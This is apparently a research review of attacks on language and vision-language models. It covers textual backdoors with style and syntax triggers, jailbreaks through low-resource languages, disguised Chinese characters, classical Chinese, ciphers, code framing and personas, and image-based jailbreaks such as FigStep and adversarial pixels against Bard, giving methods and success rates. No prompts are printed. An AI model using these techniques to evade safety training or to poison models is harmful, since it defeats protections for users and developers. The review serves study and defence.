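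These attacks need a great deal of access. In the structure study, the attacker controlled 20% of BERT's training data, or 30% when the victim later trained the model further on clean data. After this extra training, the backdoor still worked 91.5% of the time on SST-2. The researchers had in mind victims who download a dataset or a ready-made model from a stranger.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that changing a sentence's style may also change its correct label. If so, some of the style attacks' apparent successes are cases where the model correctly labeled a sentence whose meaning had changed.

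### ONION and its limits

The last defence column in the table comes from the lab's own work. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed removing the words that make a sentence improbable before the classifier reads it. ONION measures improbability with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a sentence of *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word | preceding words)).

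According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which reimplemented the method, ONION uses a small version of the language model GPT-2 to calculate a sentence's perplexity, first in full and then with each word left out in turn. A word's suspicion score is how much the perplexity falls when that word is removed. In "The acting is marmalade superb", removing "marmalade" makes the sentence far more probable, while removing "acting" does not. ONION deletes words with high scores and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

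The defence lowers accuracy only slightly, with a normal BERT model dropping from 92.2% to 91.3% on SST-2. It works fairly well against rare-word triggers. It had almost no effect on the lab's two later triggers, unusual sentence structure and unusual style, because removing a single word does not make such a sentence ordinary.

Long texts are also a problem for ONION because it reruns the language model for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION took an average of 1.52 seconds per text and failed to stop attacks on the long IMDB reviews, even when the triggers were inserted.

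Qi and colleagues tried two defences that rewrite the whole sentence. Translating each review into Chinese and back only lowered the structure trigger's success rate from 98.2% to 91.6%. Rewriting every review in one very common structure lowered it to 62.0%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell by almost 12 points to 79.3%. The researchers considered both defences too damaging to use. In 2024, other researchers proposed a defence specifically for structural triggers in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*.

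### Shared toolkits

The lab's two trigger studies give a good reason to use standard software. Both tested an older attack, which inserts a fixed sentence, against BERT on SST-2 with the ONION defense in place. The attack's success rate was 81.3% in the structure study but 30.9% in the style study, even though the inserted sentences were nearly identical. The researchers chose the amount of poisoned data separately for each study, which may explain part of the difference.

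*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) is a toolkit that puts 15 adversarial attacks into one framework, which prepares the text, queries the target model, generates the altered versions and scores the results. Researchers can run an old attack and a new one on the same model and data without rewriting either. An earlier toolkit, *TextAttack* (2020), had 16 attacks and included a comparison of published results with those from its own code. OpenAttack added support for Chinese and for more kinds of attack, including changes to whole sentences. The lab later released OpenBackdoor, a similar toolkit for textual backdoors.

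Other groups used the software for tasks the lab had not studied. For a 2024 competition on fooling misinformation classifiers, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* selected and combined attacks from both general toolkits. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) calls the toolkits excellent for widely used languages and builds a system for Tibetan, which neither covers.

A shared toolkit fixes the code but not the choice of data, number of attempts or limit on changes.

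### From classifiers to large language models

The backdoor work had the most direct influence on later research. A Fudan University group published its own style-based backdoor, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022), for much the same reason as the Tsinghua researchers. Inserted words distort a sentence and are easy to remove. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applied the idea to large language models. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) combines style with clean labels. Every poisoned training example has its correct label, so checking for wrong labels doesn't reveal the attack. Backdoors have also spread to agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf.

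The lab's two triggers have become standard tests for defences. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses both to test whether removing parts of a model disables backdoors. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses the structure trigger alongside two kinds of inserted text, with 10% of the examples outside the target category poisoned. Reusing triggers makes defences easier to compare, but a defence that succeeds against a five-year-old trigger may fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

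Word substitution is less closely linked to jailbreaks. Both can involve searching for wording that changes a model's decision, but a jailbreak search tries to raise the probability of a compliant answer rather than a wrong label. It also has no automatic check on success, so it needs a judge.

### The lab's criticism of attack research

Members of the lab were early critics of how their field measured success. In the style study, Qi and colleagues pointed out that backdoor attacks easily exceed a 90% success rate when the target has no defence, so small differences between attacks are meaningless. They therefore also tested every attack against the ONION defence. Their style-based adversarial examples fooled BERT on 91.5% of SST-2 reviews, but they reported that only 49.5% of a sample kept the original sentiment. Word substitution had almost the same success rate, and a much larger share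 of its examples kept the original sentiment.

In a broader critique, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* (2022), and again in 2023, the lab argued that much attack research lacked a realistic attacker and would be more useful as a way to evaluate models. For example, someone who wants a classifier to count a bad film review as good can simply write a good one. A spammer has a real reason to fool a classifier, but doesn't need elegant sentences or a close match to some original text. Most attack papers also assumed that their changes would look natural. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) took up this related concern by asking people to read altered texts.

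The objection about motive mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak research, because the user wants the answer and has no need to hide the attack from a human reader. It still applies when nobody would need a jailbreak for the test requests, like the questions about dating apps that Chouldechova and colleagues found in one study, or when an attack needs more access or more attempts than the supposed attacker would have. The Tsinghua researchers limited their style attack to 50 queries per text because a real service would not allow constant probing, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak method that allowed 392 attempts per request.

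Jailbreak studies have almost the same validity problem as the earlier attack experiments. People need to check the judge's decisions in a jailbreak study, much as Zang and colleagues had people check their altered reviews.

The criticism applies most strongly to backdoors. The attacker must supply a fifth of the training data, which is plausible when a small company downloads a ready-made dataset, but much less so when a large developer trains on a vast collection of documents. Qi and colleagues defended publishing their attack by arguing that researchers have to study such weaknesses openly to defend against them. They also proposed that a trusted organisation issue datasets and models with digital signatures, so users could verify where they came from.

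## Experiments with languages, Chinese script, encodings and personas

The word-substitution attacks from Tsinghua changed the wording of a text while trying to keep its meaning. Many jailbreak studies do the same with harmful requests. Researchers translate a request, respell it, scramble it or give it to an imaginary character, then check whether the model answers more often. If the meaning stays the same, a higher success rate suggests that the model has learned to refuse some forms of the request but not others.

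The results are easy to misread because attackers usually change several things at once. For example, an attacker may add a role-play instruction to a translated request and try it in nine languages. The most informative experiments test each change separately.

### Low-resource languages

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little online text for a model to learn from. The study came mainly from Alibaba's research academy in Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, not from a mainland university group.

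The researchers first used machine translation to put 15 requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages. These requests were unusually good at getting past safety training. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to about 11% of them in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For the main experiment, the researchers added 300 requests from an Anthropic collection, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages.

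Deng and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used in pretraining. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of the archive. Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1%. The researchers tested June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with randomness turned off, and varied only the language of the request. GPT-4 judged the answers after they were machine-translated into English.

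| Language of the request | Unsafe answers, ChatGPT | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| High-resource average | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource average | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource average | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one. Bengali accounts for much of the difference in ChatGPT, whose unsafe answer rate in Swahili and Javanese averages about 8%, lower than in the medium-resource languages. GPT-4 averages about 9% in Swahili and Javanese, twice its medium-resource rate.

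The figures may be lower in Swahili and Javanese because ChatGPT understood fewer of the requests. Deng and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, where an invalid answer is irrelevant or incoherent. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in each of two languages. In the first language it refuses the other 90, and in the second it refuses 50 and answers 40 with nonsense. The unsafe rate is 10% in both languages, but excluding invalid answers raises it to 17% in the second. The model is worse at refusing in the second language, but the overall unsafe rate doesn't show this because the model understands fewer of the requests.

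According to the summary in *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages and also strayed further from the question. A useful control would be a set of harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same languages. If a model answers those well but gives unsafe answers to harmful requests, the fault is in its refusal training.

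Deng and colleagues also trained ChatGPT further on safety examples in several languages. This reduced its average unsafe rate outside English by about six percentage points but made it somewhat less useful. The reduction is some evidence that the unsafe responses were caused by a lack of such examples.

An attacker can try one language after another. At least one of the nine languages produced an unsafe answer for 44.8% of the requests to ChatGPT and 27.3% of those to GPT-4. If success in each language were independent of the others, these rates would be at least 62% and 42%. The observed rates are lower because the same requests tend to succeed in several languages. They still overstate the effect of translation, since each English request was tried only once. Testing nine English paraphrases of each request would show how much of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

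These failures may also have causes other than scarce data. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a jailbreak that a model blocks in English but answers in Spanish, which has plenty of text online. It attributes such failures to safety training that concentrates on English. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) points out that some harmful meanings exist in only one language. It gives the example of "uso", which it describes as an insult only in Basque. Safety training in other languages would not teach a model to recognise this insult.

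The mainland work discussed below covers different forms of Chinese but leaves dialects largely untested. Dialects would be a useful test because many have far less written text than standard Mandarin, so a model might both understand them poorly and refuse harmful requests in them less reliably.

### Harmful questions in Chinese

Chinese is a high-resource language, so a gap between Chinese and English results is more likely to reflect safety training than comprehension. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Sydney and Tokyo, tested four commercial models on 32 harmful questions in both languages. Bilingual researchers translated the questions, and a program that compares meaning across languages confirmed that the versions were similar. The team asked each question 25 times, both directly and inside a jailbreak that combined several techniques.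 Human reviewers counted an answer as a success only if it contained concrete unsafe content.

| Model | Direct question: Chinese / English | Full jailbreak: Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% / 0% | 38.5% / 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3% / 10.8% | 84.8% / 69.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.3% / 4.7% | 76.6% / 79.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 1.3% / 0% | 89.3% / 79.7% |

Chinese prompts had the higher success rate in 21 of the researchers' 24 comparisons, which covered six versions of the prompt on four models. One exception was Gemini under the full jailbreak. The researchers concluded that Chinese prompts consistently succeed more often, which slightly overstates the result.

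The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 32 questions. Asking each one 25 times gives a precise rate for that question but doesn't make the 32 more representative. Two questions on which the full jailbreak always worked in Chinese and never in English would be enough to produce GPT-4o's six-point difference.

Huang, Yang and colleagues suggest that Chinese is harder to police because internet users have invented many euphemisms and homophones to get around keyword filters. This can't explain much of their result, since their questions were close translations from English and had little need for slang. A simpler explanation is that the models received less safety training in Chinese. The two Chinese models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1, were also less safe in Chinese than in English, despite their skill in Chinese.

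*JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tested models only in Chinese. It sorted harmful questions into 40 types of risk based on China's security requirements for generative AI services. It then varied the framing by placing each of 540 questions in 20 jailbreak templates, and ran the resulting 10,800 tests on 13 models.

The average success rate was 3.2% for the plain questions and 59.0% with the templates. The rate rose from 0.2% to 34.5% for GPT-4, and to 51.2% for InternLM2, a Chinese model that had refused every plain question. The researchers chose the 20 most effective templates from a pool of more than 1,000, so the average template would succeed less often.

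On plain questions, the five Chinese models gave harmful answers 0.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the eight foreign ones. The difference was largest for questions about violating "core socialist values", a category in Chinese regulation that foreign developers have less reason to train for. With the templates, the Chinese models averaged about 61% and the foreign ones about 58%. Both groups include small and old models, so these averages can't be used to rank the countries' current systems, but they show that a low rate on plain questions does not reliably predict resistance to the templates.

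For JailBench, Liu and colleagues translated existing jailbreak templates into Chinese but did not run the same tests in English, so the results do not show that models are especially vulnerable in Chinese. An English version with the same questions and templates would separate the effect of the language from that of the templates.

### Disguised Chinese characters

Writers can alter a Chinese word in many ways that readers still understand. Many characters share a pronunciation, and internet users jokingly write 杯具 ("cups and glasses") to mean 悲剧 ("tragedy") because both are pronounced *bēijù*. Some characters look alike because they share components, and many have a simplified and a traditional form, such as 龙 and 龍 for "dragon". Writers can also replace characters with pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters.

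A reader recovers the intended word from its sound, shape or context. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, and a different character produces different tokens. Pretraining may have included enough informal writing for the model to interpret the altered text, while its safety training contained mostly standard spelling. This is another case of mismatched generalization. A simple keyword filter is even easier to fool because it doesn't interpret meaning.

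*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the best control of any study here. It gave ten small Chinese models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, both clean and disguised versions of roughly 900 harmful Chinese questions. The researchers, at Nanyang Technological University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, disguised only the sensitive words, using pinyin, similar-sounding or similar-looking characters, mixed symbols, and characters that are invisible on screen.

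The study reports the success rate on disguised questions in six subject areas and the relative change from the clean version. The average rates in the table are approximate and calculated from those figures.

| Model | Clean questions | Disguised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 39% |
| Pangu-1B | 28% | 36% |
| Pangu-7B | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31% | 36% |
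| MiniCPM4-8B | 37% | 39% |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 38% | 39% |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 34% | 32% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39% | 36% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 34% | 31% |

The disguises mainly removed the safer models' advantage. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than Hunyuan-7B on clean questions, but the two were almost level on disguised ones. Qwen3-8B's largest increase was in adult content, from 38% to 76%.

Relative changes can exaggerate small differences. Qwen3-8B's 14% increase on privacy questions comes from one extra answer, eight out of 150 instead of seven.

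Zhou, Yan and colleagues say the changes in weaker models were small or negative because those models already failed so often that they had little room to get worse. This isn't convincing for Hunyuan-7B, which gave no harmful answer to about 61% of the clean questions. It may have failed to understand some of the disguised ones, a problem Hong and colleagues also found in their comparison. Asking each model to restore the disguised words, or to answer harmless questions with the same disguises, would test this.

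The study's successes include harmful answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are less serious than explaining how to do harm. The open questions are closer to a real jailbreak and had the highest success rates, typically between 45% and 65%. A safety model from the Qwen family judged the responses, and three of the ten target models also came from that family. If the judge misread some disguised requests, the reported rates could be too high or too low.

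CSSBench covers only Mandarin, and the researchers note that it leaves out dialects and mixed-language text, among other things. They also warn against applying the results to larger models.

### Classical Chinese

Classical Chinese was China's formal written language for about two thousand years. It omits many words that modern Chinese requires and relies heavily on allusion. For example, the four characters 守株待兔 literally mean "guard stump await rabbit". They allude to a man who waited by a tree stump in the hope of catching another rabbit there, and Chinese readers understand them to mean trusting foolishly to luck. None of the characters means luck or foolishness, so a filter that searches for words with those meanings would not detect the phrase.

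Classical Chinese also has a large surviving literature, unlike a low-resource language, and models learn a good deal of it. Huang, Qin and colleagues argue that models understand requests in classical Chinese but that safety training, which uses modern text, does not cover them. Their team included researchers from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Renmin and Beihang universities, Alibaba and two universities in Singapore.

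One attack method rewrites a request in classical Chinese, adds roles, metaphors and other framing, and searches automatically for the best combination. Researchers tested it on six large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It succeeded on all 50 requests in the main test set for every model. On two other sets, of 100 and 60 requests, it succeeded at least 98% of the time.

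A test on Claude 3.7 shows that little of this is due to the language. Classical Chinese alone succeeded on nine of 50 requests, or 18%. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 31%. Adding the framing raised the success rate to 60%, and adding the automatic search raised it to 100%. Running the same framing and search in modern Chinese would show whether classical Chinese adds anything to them. A rival method that does not depend on classical Chinese also reached high rates on Grok 3 (98%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (92%), but only 40% on Claude 3.7.

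The scoring was also lenient. A language model rated each answer's compliance from 0 to 5, and a rating of 3 counted as a success if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. Claude's successful answers had an average harm score of 3.14, apparently on the same scale, so most of them must have barely qualified. The other five models averaged more than 4.7.

Translation affected the measurement too. The judge read the answers in English translation, and the measured success rate on Claude fell from 100% to 90% when the answers were left untranslated. The translation program, which ran on a DeepSeek model, was also instructed to explain allusions, so the judge may have seen clearer advice than the target model wrote. Human reviewers checked the results, but their error rate was not reported.

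A guard model that screened both requests and answers reduced the attack's success rate to between 22% and 40% on the three models tested with it.

### Encodings and computer code

*A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* treats a custom cipher as a kind of invented language. The comparison is useful because ciphers show, even more clearly than translation does, that a model's ability to read a request is separate from its tendency to refuse it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan et al., 2023), a study from Shenzhen, introduced conversing with a model in cipher to avoid its safety training.

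A cipher works only if the model can read it. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Fudan University, removed much of this limitation by scrambling each request and supplying a rule for restoring it. It presented the request and the rule together as a programming task. The researchers assumed that a safety-trained model first recognises what the user intends and then decides how to respond. On that assumption, an attack has to hide the intention at the first step and still let the model understand the request at the second.

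CodeChameleon tested seven models from 2023 with 820 harmful requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. Its attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on average. On GPT-4 the success rate was 86.6%, compared with 57.6% for the earlier cipher method and 6.0% for translation into other languages. On the smallest Llama 2 model, CodeChameleon succeeded 86.5% of the time and the cipher method 16.2%.

CodeChameleon succeeded less often on the two Vicuna models (65% and 69%), although other attacks broke them more than 90% of the time. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker programming ability. As with other encodings, a model needs some skill for this kind of attack to work. However, greater skill did not always make a model more vulnerable. The attack succeeded 74.5% of the time on the largest Llama 2 model, somewhat less often than on the smallest.

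The Fudan researchers tested each part of the attack separately on the Llama 2 models. Scrambling the request raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the instructions were in ordinary prose and by 63 points when they were written as a programming task. Leaving out the rule for unscrambling the request lowered the rate by 30 to 47 points, depending on the model. The request therefore had to be both unfamiliar and readable to the model. The full attack also told the model not to use refusal phrases, but this can't explain most of the result, because unscrambled requests rarely succeeded.

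The study also includes the comprehension check that CSSBench lacks, in which the Llama 2 models were asked to restore the scrambled requests. The models recovered the exact words at most 14% of the time, but GPT-4 judged that 86% to 97% of the restored requests kept the original aim. The high success rates were therefore not just the result of a judge mistaking confused replies for harmful ones.

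This check also complicates the researchers' explanation. If a model can write out the harmful request in plain words, the scrambling hasn't hidden the user's intention from it. It may still answer because it has already begun the programming task. In another experiment, the researchers began Llama 2 models' answers with an agreeable first line. The models then gave harmful answers to at least 88% of requests, without any scrambling. The way an answer begins may matter as much as whether the model recognises the user's intention.

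*CodeAttack* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), a study involving Shanghai AI Laboratory, also tested whether safety training carries over from ordinary language to code. The method converts natural-language instructions into code representations, according to Huang, Qin and colleagues. The paper's title describes the weakness as a failure of safety training to generalise.

Attacks written as code are a more practical concern than ciphers because many people use models for programming. A developer could train a model to refuse every scrambled message with little loss to ordinary users, but not to refuse all code. A good control for these attacks is therefore a set of harmless programming tasks in the same form. If a defence makes the model refuse those too, it has lowered the attack success rate through over-refusal.

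### Personas and fictional frames

A persona attack gives the model a character to play or sets the request inside a story. The harmful request can stay in plain language that the model easily understands, so the attack tests how the model handles competing objectives. The model has learned to stay in character and follow a user's instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests.

Deng and colleagues added a popular role-play instruction from a public website to their 315 English requests. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose from 0.6% to 72.1% and GPT-4's from 1.0% to 28.3%. Translating the requests as well raised the average rates to 80.9% and 40.7%. With the role-play instruction, the rates differed little between high-resource and low-resource languages, so the instruction had a much larger effect than the language.

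However, the instruction combined a role with explicit orders to ignore safety rules. A proper test of the persona would remove one of the two and keep the other.

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested their jailbreak by removing one part at a time. Without the role and setting, the success rate in English fell by 23 to 27 points on all four models. In Chinese, it fell by 9 points on GPT-4o and by about 24 on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, but rose by 17 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training works differently in the two languages. A role doesn't always help an attacker and may sometimes make a request look more suspicious.

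Another part of the same jailbreak asked the model to treat the topic as a balanced debate. Removing this instruction had a larger effect than removing the role in seven of the eight combinations of model and language, so an academic or journalistic framing can apparently contribute more to a jailbreak's success than an imaginary character. On Qwen-Max in Chinese, removing the instruction lowered the success rate from 89% to 29%.

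Removing one part of a complicated attack does not show what that part would do alone. The debate framing might depend on the role, or two parts might have the same effect, so that removing either one changes little. Adding each part separately to the plain question would help distinguish these cases.

Ding and colleagues at Nanjing University introduced another method in this family, ReNeLLM, in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023). Its "nested" prompts place the harmful request inside another, more ordinary task. Liu and colleagues drew on ReNeLLM in collecting templates for JailBench, so some of the rise from 3.2% to 59.0% may come from frames of this kind.

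A fictional setting alone is not enough to jailbreak models reliably. Liu and colleagues compared attack methods on the same 13 models and found that DeepInception, which relies on imaginary scenes, succeeded only 5.0% of the time on average. A method based on the attacks by Wei and colleagues averaged 61.2%, and JailBench's own method averaged 69.1%. The gap may partly reflect how strictly each judge scores fiction. A story that mentions a crime without giving usable instructions is effectively a refusal, but a lenient judge might count it as a success.

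### Models from 2025 and 2026

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, although two appeared that year. For models released in 2025, the evidence is best for framing and Chinese script.

Old jailbreak templates seem to be much less effective on newer models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPTFuzzer, a 2023 method that produces variations on known templates, succeeded on 77.3% of requests to Qwen1.5-7B and 22.7% of those to Qwen2-7B. Huang, Qin and colleagues reported 2% for the much larger Qwen3 model. They used different requests and a different judge, so the three figures are not exactly comparable, but the decline is large. It is also uneven across developers, as GPTFuzzer succeeded on 0% of requests to Claude 3.7 and 52% of those to Grok 3.

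Framing still works when attackers update it. The classical Chinese attack succeeded on 2025 models from several companies, and prompts developed on one model transferred to others between 76% and 96% of the time. Classical Chinese alone succeeded 18% of the time on Claude 3.7, so the framing and the search seem to explain most of the attack's continued success. Character disguises still affected some small models from 2025, including Qwen3-8B, but this section covers no matching test on large models.

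The main results on low-resource languages and CodeChameleon come from tests on 2023 models, so their success rates should not be applied to current systems. Repeating the experiments would be fairly simple because both teams released their materials, but developers may have since used the published requests in safety training. A model could then refuse all of them and still answer similar requests it had never seen.

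## Experiments with images and other non-text inputs

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image-reading component to an existing chat model, whose safety training may have used only text. Researchers at mainland universities have tested whether such a model still refuses a harmful request when part or all of the request is presented as an image. They have displayed requests as images of text, used a model's gradients to alter pixels, and split requests between an image and a sentence.

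### How a vision-language model reads a picture

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) explain in *FigStep*, a study led from Tsinghua University. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. For example, an encoder might cut a picture 336 pixels square into patches 14 pixels square, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches with one vector each. A connector, often a small network, converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and writes an answer. In the notation of Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), whose *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* comes from Renmin University,

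*y* = *M*([*W* · *E*(*i*), *t*]),

where *i* is the picture, *t* the text, *E* the encoder, *W* the connector, *M* the language model and *y* the answer.

Training teaches the connector to preserve meaning. Given the vectors for a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, the language model should be able to write "a red bicycle". But the model may still fail to refuse a harmful request in a picture, because the converted vectors may differ from those of the typed words it learned to refuse. Gong and colleagues describe the two kinds of vector as matched in meaning but not in safety. This is another form of mismatched generalization.

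Li and colleagues first tested whether simply including a picture makes models less likely to refuse. They had GPT-4 write 750 harmful instructions about violence, financial crime, privacy, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Each model received every instruction as text alone, with a blank picture, and with a related harmful photograph. A model trained on human judgements of harm scored the answers. The researchers also tested the language model underlying each system.

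| Model | Underlying language model | Text only | Text and blank picture | Text and harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

For LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, a blank picture raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points, and a harmful photograph raised it by another 14. The instruction was always in plain text, so the increase did not come from hiding harmful words in the picture. Adding any picture seems to put some models in a situation that their safety training didn't cover. But for GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, a blank picture did not raise the success rate, and a harmful one raised it by only about two points.

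Gemini Pro Vision gave no harmful answers to 750 text-only instructions, although its underlying language model gave harmful answers 7.5% of the time. The zero may be due to a filter or a technical restriction rather than better safety training.

Li and colleagues suggest that training a language model on pictures makes it refuse harmful requests less often, and that the effect is greater when developers change more of its weights. Their cleanest comparison is between two versions of LLaVA-1.5. The version with all its language-model weights retrained gave harmful answers to 68.1% of instructions paired with harmful photographs, compared with 62.8% for the version with lighter retraining. The two versions' rates were almost equal on text alone. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT-4's developers left its language model unchanged and its rate of harmful answers still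 rose from 2.8% to 23.5%.

### Harmful text shown as a picture

FigStep shows the model a picture of a harmful request and adds a harmless typed instruction to complete what the picture shows. The attack is black-box and needs only one message. Gong and colleagues tested it with 500 questions that GPT-4 had written on ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They tried the attack five times on each question and counted it as successful if any try worked. Human reviewers judged the answers, reading 66,000 of them over the whole study.

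| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The result for MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 is the most informative because that language model had strict safety training. CogVLM shows a larger increase, but its low rate on typed questions was mostly due to confused replies, which often said that the picture contained no such information when there was no picture. The largest Vicuna model already answered most questions, so the attack could raise its rate only slightly.

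The researchers varied the parts of the attack on a random subset of 50 questions.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's picture without the typed instruction | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Picture of the original question, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
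| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving the same words from text to a picture raised the success rate by 32 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 60 on MiniGPT-4, which is good evidence that the picture matters on those two models. CogVLM's rise is harder to interpret because the model handled text-only messages so poorly. The picture isn't enough by itself, since LLaVA-1.5 never complied when the researchers just displayed the original question and asked for an answer. The attack also depends on giving the model a task to finish, which is an example of competing objectives.

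Repeated tries explain only part of FigStep's success. With a single try, it succeeded on 82% of the 50 questions on LLaVA-1.5 and about 60% on the other two models. The choice of judge made about as much difference as the number of tries. An automatic judge put the five-try rates at 72%, 72% and 64%, about 20 points below the human verdicts. Unlike this one, the judges discussed earlier mostly counted too many successes.

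Gong and colleagues compared FigStep with five text-only jailbreaks on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. The 150 test questions covered three topics, and the model had never answered any of them when they were typed. FigStep succeeded on 69% of the questions and DeepInception, the best text-only method, on 43%. A cipher method succeeded on 2% and translation into other languages on 3%. DeepInception did much worse in JailBench, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

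The study also looked at the models' internal representations. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 represented harmless and harmful questions differently when the questions were typed, but the two groups overlapped when the questions were presented as images. This supports the idea that safety training does not carry over to images, but does not prove it, because the researchers compressed the representations into two dimensions to plot them, which could have hidden a difference that the model uses. CogVLM did not separate the two groups in either format.

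FigStep was less effective on OpenAI's models. It succeeded on 34% of the 50 questions for GPT-4V and 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. OpenAI had said that it used a program to read the text in pictures and look for harmful content. This program was probably blocking some of the attacks, because the success rates rose to 52% and 56% when Gong and colleagues made the text harder to see.

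### Pixels optimised against a model

An attacker can also change a picture's pixels slightly so that a model misreads it, while a person sees almost the same picture. This is the visual counterpart of the word-substitution attacks from Tsinghua. Finding a change that works can be easier with images, because pixel values can be adjusted by tiny amounts, while a word has to be replaced with a different one.

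Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), at Tsinghua and the company RealAI, tried this on Google's chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*. They had no access to Bard's weights, so they used three open image encoders as stand-ins. For each original picture *x*₀, they searched for a similar picture *x* that maximised

Σ ‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*x*₀)‖²,

where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the vector that encoder *k* produces. The sum measures how differently the encoders represent the two pictures. If Bard's own encoder works in a similar way, a change that misleads all three stand-ins may mislead Bard too.

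The researchers gave Bard 100 altered pictures and asked it to describe them. It misidentified the main object in 22 and rejected five more. It made no such mistakes with the unaltered pictures. The same altered pictures misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the pictures, so its 26 errors were 37% of the 70 it accepted.

The 22%, 45% and 86% figures measure errors in image recognition, not jailbreak success. In one successful attack, Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, which is a mistake but not a harmful answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the figures as evidence of how easy it is to bypass the models' safety mechanisms.

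Two other experiments in the study did test safety mechanisms. Bard normally rejected pictures of human faces and violent or pornographic content. After the researchers altered the pixels, Bard accepted 36 of 100 violent, bloody or pornographic pictures. It accepted 4% to 38% of the altered face pictures, and the rate was higher when the researchers allowed larger changes or used pictures with lower resolution.

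Optimising pictures against several stand-in encoders appeared to help the attack transfer to Bard. In a test with 20 pictures, Bard was fooled at most once when they were optimised against a single encoder and four times when they were optimised against all three. The trend is plausible but uncertain, since each picture changes the success rate by five percentage points.

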